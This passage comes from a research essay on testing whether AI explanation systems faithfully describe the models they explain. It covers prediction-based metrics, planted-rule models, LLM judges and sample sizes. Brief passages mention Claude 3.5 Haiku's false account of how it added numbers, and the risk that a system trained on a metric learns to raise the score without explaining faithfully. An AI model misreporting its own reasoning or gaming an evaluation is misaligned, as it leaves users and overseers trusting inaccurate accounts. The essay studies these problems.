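The high score for reasoning is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Hong and Roth picked the second question at random from those about the same passage, so the reasoning could help just by containing facts from the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which makes it easy to predict that the model won't say when that office was founded. Reasoning from one model also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24.0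 points for its own answers and an average gain of 18.2 points for other models' answers. On Mayne and colleagues' tabular questions, where the second input was a different record, the Qwen models' written reasoning helped less than their shorter explanations to users.

Both studies measure what a reader can predict, which is only part of faithfulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it had carried the one would pass a prediction test, because anyone who adds that way will predict the right sums. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's internal weights is perfectly faithful, but it would fail the test because nobody could use it to predict anything. Prediction tests are therefore best suited to questions about what a model responds to, such as "did her age matter?", and can't show how it carries out the computation.

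### Models with a known rule

Testers can sometimes make sure they know the right answer by building the model themselves. A tester could generate patient records in which diabetes depends only on whether glucose exceeds a set limit, then train a classifier on them. After checking that changes to other features don't affect the classifier's output, the tester can ask the explanation system why a patient was flagged. If it cites her weight, the answer is wrong, and the tester can also see whether the attribution method or the wording introduced the mistake.

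The test works better if the classifier follows a rule that nobody would guess. A system that ignores the classifier and writes whatever sounds medically sensible will do well if the rule is about glucose, but it will fail if the rule is that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

Researchers have also run tests with known answers on language models. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris trained models to give chosen weights to features of a flat. The hint experiments plant one influence in the prompt, and AObench checks activation oracles against known answers. These tests can show that an explanation system can report a fact about a model, and can expose a system that makes things up.

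A tester has to be sure that the model learned the intended rule. Hooker and colleagues planted an answer in artificial data to check ROAR. Each example had 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

The label $y$ depends on the sign of $z$, and the list $\mathbf{a}$ is zero for all but the first four features. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16 features by the amounts in $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little separate noise to each. When the researchers deleted the 12 "uninformative" features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began deleting the four informative features. They concluded that deletion without retraining had given a worthless ranking a good score.

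The formula suggests another reading. Although the 12 features contain no information about the label, they reveal the shared noise, so a model can use them to subtract it from the other four. Suppose a glucose meter reads too high on hot days and each record includes the room temperature. A good classifier would use the temperature to correct the reading, even though temperature carries no information about diabetes. If a user asks whether the classifier uses room temperature, the faithful answer is yes. Plain deletion may therefore have been right about what the original model used, whereas ROAR measured where the information was in the data.

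Even when testers know the planted rule for certain, a good score may not carry over to ordinary models. A planted rule is usually short enough to state in a sentence, but an ordinary model's behavior may depend on thousands of weak influences that no sentence can capture. Training a model on many examples of one rule may also make that rule easier to detect or report than something the model picked up in passing. Designers should worry if their system fails on a simple planted rule, but even if it passes, they still need to test it on the model its users will ask about.

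### Do randomness and unnatural inputs spoil the tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They object mainly to tests that change the input and watch the output, because the three assumptions listed by Jacovi and Goldberg don't hold for language models. They set simulatability aside in a footnote, as rooted in both faithfulness and plausibility, so some of their objections may not apply to NSG.

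They object that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one run proves little. This does affect NSG, because Mayne and colleagues recorded one output for each input. But they also ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer:

| Model | Measured NSG | Highest possible NSG given the randomness |
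|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% |

Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. The rest must come from the explanations or from the predictors' failure to use them. The objection is stronger against conclusions about a single case, such as the traffic dilemma.

Language models are also sensitive to wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an answer, so a tester may mistake an effect of punctuation for an effect of the feature that changed. NSG reduces this risk by using the same template to describe both records. Mayne and colleagues also varied Qwen3 32B's role in the prompt, for example from diagnosis assistant to physician to cardiologist. NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%, with no significant difference. The check covered only three datasets, and individual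 answers may still have changed because of the wording even though the average was stable.

The objection about unnatural inputs is strongest against deletion tests, for the reasons the damaged photographs showed. Deleting words from a prompt can even make a language model refuse to answer. Artificial counterfactuals can also be unnatural. One earlier method that Mayne and colleagues tried produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. For five of their seven datasets, they avoid such cases by taking both records from the same real dataset. In the other two, the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the traffic dilemmas. Real data can cause problems too if a model recognizes it. In four cases, Gemini 3 Pro remarked that a question came from a well-known diabetes dataset, though such remarks were very rare.

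Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model may still label a review positive after every word that expresses a feeling is removed. This is less of a problem for the tests than they suggest. If the model's explanation cited those words, the unchanged answer is a reason to doubt the explanation, as they acknowledge, but it isn't proof, because the model might use the words when they are present and guess when they are missing. NSG handles this better because it swaps one realistic value for another, leaving no gap for the model to fill.

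Their critique is therefore good reason to distrust deletion scores for language models and to repeat every test several times. It doesn't show that faithfulness is impossible to measure, and NSG addresses much of the critique for yes-or-no questions about short records. Open-ended answers are harder to test. When Mayne and colleagues applied NSG to multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, they needed a language model to write the counterfactuals, and they describe free-text answers as an open problem.

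### Acting on an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge explanations by their *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. They suggest that language models could put the output of other explanation methods into plain words for people without training, or give decision-makers arguments to weigh, such as the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis. Several models could also contribute different viewpoints to a group's discussion. Tests could measure whether people interpret the explanations correctly, make more accurate decisions, or override good advice less often. The paper is an opinion piece and doesn't report any such tests.

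The proposal tests whether an explanation helps people make decisions. NSG doesn't measure this, and an explanation can make a model predictable without helping anyone decide. But a test of decisions can't replace a test of faithfulness, because the random highlights imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg would pass the decision test.

Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments rather than accounts of the model's reasoning. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and its value doesn't depend on whether the model used it. But she can't tell from a good medical argument why the model flagged the patient.

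For some actions, the two kinds of test are nearly the same. For example, rerunning the loan model without the applicant's debts tests both whether the explanation she was given left out another reason and whether paying off the debts would get her the loan.

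## Testing a whole system: what would count as progress

A system has to understand the user's question, find a true explanation, word it correctly, and keep to it when the user asks follow-up questions. The user needs all of these to work at once, but researchers usually test them separately. The table compares four of their tests: the TalkToModel study, the suite that accompanies SimXAI, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), and the AObench tasks for activation oracles.

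| | TalkToModel study | SimXAI suite | NSG | AObench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Yes, by exact match with a correct parse | Yes, but only the choice of function | No | No |
| Truth of the explanation | No | No | Yes, through predictions on similar inputs | Partly, since some tasks have known answers |
| Wording | No, it uses templates | Yes, against the tool's output | Not separately | Only vagueness and invented details |
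| Conversation | Only whether the system could process each message | Yes, use of earlier turns | No | No |
| What users understand | Whether they can retrieve a result | Whether they can retrieve a result | No, language models make the predictions | No |

Neither of the two tests of complete conversational systems checks whether the explanations are true, and the two tests that do check this don't involve users. AObench goes furthest in checking where an answer comes from. One of its 11 tasks takes activations recorded at identical words in different contexts, gives them to the oracle, and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. But researchers write all the questions, so a good score doesn't show that an oracle could answer a doctor's questions.

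The questions also make some of these tests easier than real use. Slack and colleagues wrote their parsing questions to cover every operation in TalkToModel at least twice, so the questions were based on what the system could do. Both user studies asked only questions that the system could answer. Participants in the study by Nguyen and colleagues still chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each version of the system, and each of these was a failure. Such a test favors a system that never declines, and it doesn't show whether the system would decline when it should.

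### Scoring truth and naturalness on the same answers

Two recent tests score both qualities on the same explanations. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, tested six small language models that answered medical questions and explained their answers. They gave each model a plausibility score $P$ and a faithfulness score $F$, both from 0 to 1, and combined them with the harmonic mean:

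$$T=\frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a model can't make up for unfaithful explanations by being convincing. On questions about pain treatment, Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness. Its combined score was 0.36, whereas an ordinary average would have been 0.51.

The formula is sensible, but its input scores are weaker. Half of the plausibility score measures similarity to an expert's explanation, so a model loses points for accurately describing its own bad reasoning. The other half measures consistency, on which every model scored at least 0.96. A model that consistently wrote nonsense could therefore score about 0.5 for plausibility. In one of the faithfulness tests, a larger model derives questions from the explained model's explanation, and the explained model then judges whether the explanation answers them. *When Do Explanations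 Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reuses this test but, to save money, has the explained model write the questions too. A model could then score well by writing easy questions, without explaining itself any more faithfully.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a whole system. They trained three models with different rewards to play Crafter, a survival game. One model seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, an explanation system answers a question about one of these models, such as why it crafted a pickaxe instead of a sword.

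The researchers score faithfulness by having a language model read the explanation and write five predictions of what the player would do if the situation changed. They then make each change, run the player and count the correct predictions. A language model also scores how informative, relevant and fluent the explanation is.

| Explanation system | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
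|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools and a plan | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, then told to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims checked against the player (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools was told which action the player chose and how the player scored its top options. It couldn't test anything on the player, but its fluency score was almost perfect. Giving it explanation tools barely improved its faithfulness. FAX was much more faithful because it splits its draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones. If a draft says the player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the situation and run the player again. If the player does the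 same thing, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without these tests barely helped, so the improvement came from running the player.

Checking can also reject true claims. In the earlier loan example, FAX's rule would reject the claim that income supported the approval, because the applicant's collateral was enough without the income. With the checks, the system uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without them.

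Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their test can vary in difficulty because each explanation produces its own predictions. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may produce easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX might also score higher by repeating the results of changes it has already tried, because the game's scoring rule counts every correct prediction equally. Kim and colleagues did not check whether the explanations help people predict what the players do.

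### Why separate averages are not enough

Both of these tests report an average for each quality, which leaves out how often one answer has all of them. Suppose a system understands 93% of questions, finds a true explanation for 85% and words 92% of its explanations correctly. These rates are invented, but existing tests report similar ones for understanding and wording. If the errors are independent, the share of answers that are right throughout is

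$$0.93\times0.85\times0.92\approx0.73$$

More than a quarter of the answers go wrong in at least one step, although no step fails more than 15% of the time. If errors in different answers are also independent, the chance of getting every answer right in a five-question conversation is only about 20%.

Real errors probably aren't independent. The share of answers that are right throughout could range from 70%, if no two errors fell on the same question, to 85%, if they all fell on the same difficult questions. We can't work out the true figure from the three separate rates, so someone has to follow individual answers from start to finish.

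The difference can be much larger when scores are lower. Here are two invented systems that each answer 100 questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True and natural | 45 | 5 |
| True but not natural | 5 | 45 |
| Natural but not true | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | 45 | 5 |
| All true answers | 50 | 50 |
| All natural answers | 50 | 50 |

Both systems score 50% for truth and 50% for naturalness, so both have a harmonic mean of 0.5. But system A gives a usable answer 45 times and system B only five times. Another 45 of system B's answers read well but are false. A system could easily end up like system B if it printed raw lists of SHAP values whenever it ran a tool and wrote fluent guesses whenever it didn't.

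Averages are more informative when one score is very high. If 97% of answers are fluent, nearly every true answer must be fluent. But an average such as FAX's 0.46 can arise in several ways. Every explanation might lead to two or three correct predictions out of five, or nearly half might lead to all five and the rest to none. A doctor could use the second system if it indicated which answers to trust.

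### A test of complete answers

Researchers have already developed most of what a better test needs. No study described here combines all of the following steps.

1. Choose the explained models. Build some of them to follow known rules, including rules that contradict common sense, such as asthma lowering the risk of dying. Train others on real data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect questions from people who would use such a system. Tell them what the model does, but don't show them the list of tools.
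3. Add questions that nothing in the model can answer, such as whether a patient's low estimate assumes prompt treatment.
4. Add leading follow-ups, such as "So it was her age?" Make half of the suggestions correct, so that a system can't pass by always disagreeing.
5. Check whether each answer is true. For a model with a known rule, compare the answer with the rule. For an ordinary model, test each claim by running the model on changed inputs, and change several features together when one might substitute for another.
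6. Ask people to rate how natural each answer is. Show them the question and the conversation, but hide which system answered and whether the answer was true.
7. Ask other people to predict the model's output on new inputs, some with the answer and some without it. Choose the inputs before seeing any answers.

Choosing the inputs in advance gives every system the same test, and Kim and colleagues suggest this as an addition to their own test. Steps 6 and 7 use different people because someone who has just praised an answer may be reluctant to doubt it.

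The test checks truth in two ways because neither is enough alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. A list of individually true claims can still give a reader the wrong idea, which the predictions would reveal. An explanation can also lead to correct predictions while describing the wrong computation, as in the example of carrying the one. Known rules help catch this error only if the testers know how the model applies them.

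Three numbers would summarise the results. The most important is the joint pass rate, the share of questions that get an answer with no faults. To pass, an answer must address what the user meant, make no false claim about the model, read naturally, agree with any earlier answers that were correct, and include everything the user needs to know what to expect. For example, telling a loan applicant only about her debts would fail if the model would reject her application for another reason even without them. When a question has no answer, the system passes by declining and saying why.

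The misleading rate is the share of questions whose answers either make a false claim about the model or lead most people to get a prediction wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Measuring the second part requires the comparison with people who saw no answer. Mayne and colleagues counted highly misleading explanations without such a comparison.

The third number is the share of questions the system declined, reported separately for answerable and unanswerable ones. Without it, a system that hardly ever answers can look excellent. The activation oracle with an agreement filter was right 94% of the time when it answered, but it declined about four questions in five. In a milder case from Shailya and colleagues, the medical model Meditron scored fairly well on one of their faithfulness tests because it tended to reply "Unknown" by default.

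Some answers will fit none of these categories, such as a true answer that is too technical to read or one too vague to check. These answers fail, but they don't mislead anyone, so testers should count them separately.

### What to compare the results with

A joint pass rate of 60% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Templates provide one baseline, because they show how often a system can pass using fixed wording that preserves the computed result. A system that writes more freely should pass more often than templates without misleading people more often.

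Another useful comparison is a language model that is given the input and the output but can't run the explained model or its tools. Its explanations can only be guesses, though on familiar subjects they are good ones. Kim and colleagues tested this on the diabetes, COMPAS and German Credit data, where a random explanation would score about 0.5 for faithfulness. The language model without tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.65 for TalkToModel and 0.70 for FAX, even though only those two systems received a description of the dataset.

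The guesser did well because the classifiers had learned roughly what anyone would expect, for instance that high glucose suggests diabetes. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The guesser's average score fell, because it still relied on its expectations, while FAX's stayed about the same. So a good score on familiar data isn't evidence that a system examined the model. Classifiers with surprising rules should separate FAX from the guesser much more clearly.

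The comparison also has to be fair to the system being tested. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. With activations from only the last token, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5, which was worse than those of a language model that read the full text. With activations from the last 50 tokens, they averaged 2.10, which was better than the language model's.

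The final comparison is with no explanation. It shows how well people can predict the model's behavior from one input and its output, which is often quite well, and whether an explanation makes their predictions worse.

### How many questions

The misleading rate is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because in a good system it should be small. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $E$ at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

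$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

questions. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives

$$n=\frac{3.84\times0.05\times0.95}{0.02^2}\approx456$$

Most existing tests of wording and conversation are much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues used 71 questions to test whether replies preserved the tool's output. With that many questions, the margin of error would be about five points, so if the measured rate were 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 10%. Even if a system made no misleading statements in 71 answers, its true rate could still be about 4%.

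The figure of 456 is for one system and one overall rate. A tester who wants the rate for surprising results, or for leading follow-ups, needs that many questions of each kind. Comparing two systems takes more questions, about 1,060 for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 5%, or somewhat fewer if both systems answered the same questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one patient provide less information than one question about each of ten patients, because a single bad explanation can spoil all ten answers.

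A company that wants to put an explanation system in a hospital can afford this. It may be too expensive for a small research group, particularly because several people need to rate each answer, which is partly why letting language models do the rating is appealing.

### Can language models do the rating?

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often a language model's ratings matched a person's. The ratings matched about 90% of the time on whether a reply preserved the tool's output, and more than 80% of the time on whether it used the conversation coherently. Ratings of whether a question depended on earlier turns matched about 90% of the time for the sentiment model but only 76.6% of the time for the heart-rate model.

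Agreement of 90% is too low for measuring a rare fault. Suppose 5% of answers are misleading and a judge mislabels 10% of both misleading and good answers. Among 1,000 answers, the judge correctly flags 45 of the 50 misleading ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 good ones. It reports a misleading rate of 14%, and about two thirds of the answers it flags are fine. Asking more questions makes the 14% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 5%.

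Testers can correct the figure if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}=\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.05$$

But they can learn those error rates only from answers that people have labelled, including enough misleading ones. A small mistake in the rates also matters a lot. If the real false alarm rate were 12% instead of 10%, the corrected figure would fall by half, to about 2.6%.

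Giving the judge less to decide helps. In the test by Kim and colleagues, a language model writes the predictions, but running the player determines whether they are right. Even so, FAX's answers scored 0.46 in one evaluation and 0.40 in another, because the language model wrote different predictions each time. The ranking seems more reliable than the scores. A smaller judge gave lower scores but still ranked FAX first, although both judges were from the same model family.

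Judges have more trouble with open-ended explanations. Bauer and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to correctly label an oracle's answers as good or bad, even with explicit criteria, and they recommend reading the answers as well as scoring them. A reasonable compromise is to use language models for frequent checks during development and people for published results.

### Training on the test

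Once developers train a system to do well on a test, a high score is weaker evidence that it does anything else well. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to increase NSG. This might produce more faithful explanations, but a model could also learn to raise the score by filling its explanations with whatever the predictors respond to. The checker that He and Martens use has a simpler version of this problem, since vague wording could pass it.

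Bauer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to improve an oracle by rewarding specific, insightful answers that followed instructions. Its scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and the team wasn't confident that researchers would find the new version more useful. They blame the unreliable judge for much of the difficulty.

Developers can still train on tests of faithfulness, and training a system to make checkable statements about models is probably necessary. But they need other models and questions to evaluate the result. Models with known rules are convenient for this because testers can easily build new ones for each test. If a system trained to raise NSG also identified rules it had never seen in training, it would probably have learned something general about explaining models.

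### How many misleading answers are acceptable?

The acceptable rate of misleading explanations depends on the harm they could do. If a film service wrongly explains one recommendation in 20, the worst result is usually a wasted evening. At the same rate, a clinic that asked 40 questions a day would get two misleading explanations, and some could affect treatment. The clinic might accept a system that declined to answer more questions if it misled less often, but the film service probably wouldn't.

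The kind of error also matters. Misstating a patient's glucose by one unit and reversing the effect of asthma both produce false claims, but only the reversal is likely to change what a doctor does. Testers could ask doctors beforehand which errors would affect a decision and report those errors separately. Testers should also report the error rate for different groups of people, because the earlier work on loan and employment narratives found that some groups received false explanations more often than others.

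An average can't rule out rare but disastrous mistakes. Mayne and colleagues make this point about NSG and warn that it may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical. A test of 456 questions could easily miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 answers, so a hospital would also need to search for the questions its system handles worst.

### What progress would look like

Suppose the test gave these invented results for 100 answerable questions:

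| | Passed | Misleading | Declined | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 50 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Language model that only guesses | 35 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| New system X | 65 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| New system Y | 65 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| New system Z | 20 | 1 | 75 | 4 |

System X would be progress because it passes more often than templates, declines less and is no more misleading. A quarter of System Y's answers are misleading, and users wouldn't know which ones. People might well still prefer it in a survey, because it passes as often as System X and never makes them wait for a better-informed answer. System Z has the lowest misleading rate, so a developer who reported only that rate could make it look like the best system. It passes far less often than templates do, though it might suit a few uses where a false explanation would do serious harm.

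Several results that developers like to report would not show progress by themselves. Fluency is already close to its maximum, even for language models that can't run the explained model to check what they write. Retrieving results faster is useful, but the results may be wrong. Higher faithfulness scores on familiar data may only mean that the system and the model both follow common sense, so they are weak evidence of progress unless the guessing language model scores clearly lower.

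The most convincing result would come from testing on models that contradict common sense. Language models make many of their worst errors on these models, and the guessing language model should do badly on them. If a system passed as often on surprising rules as on ordinary ones, its users could begin to trust it when they most need an explanation.
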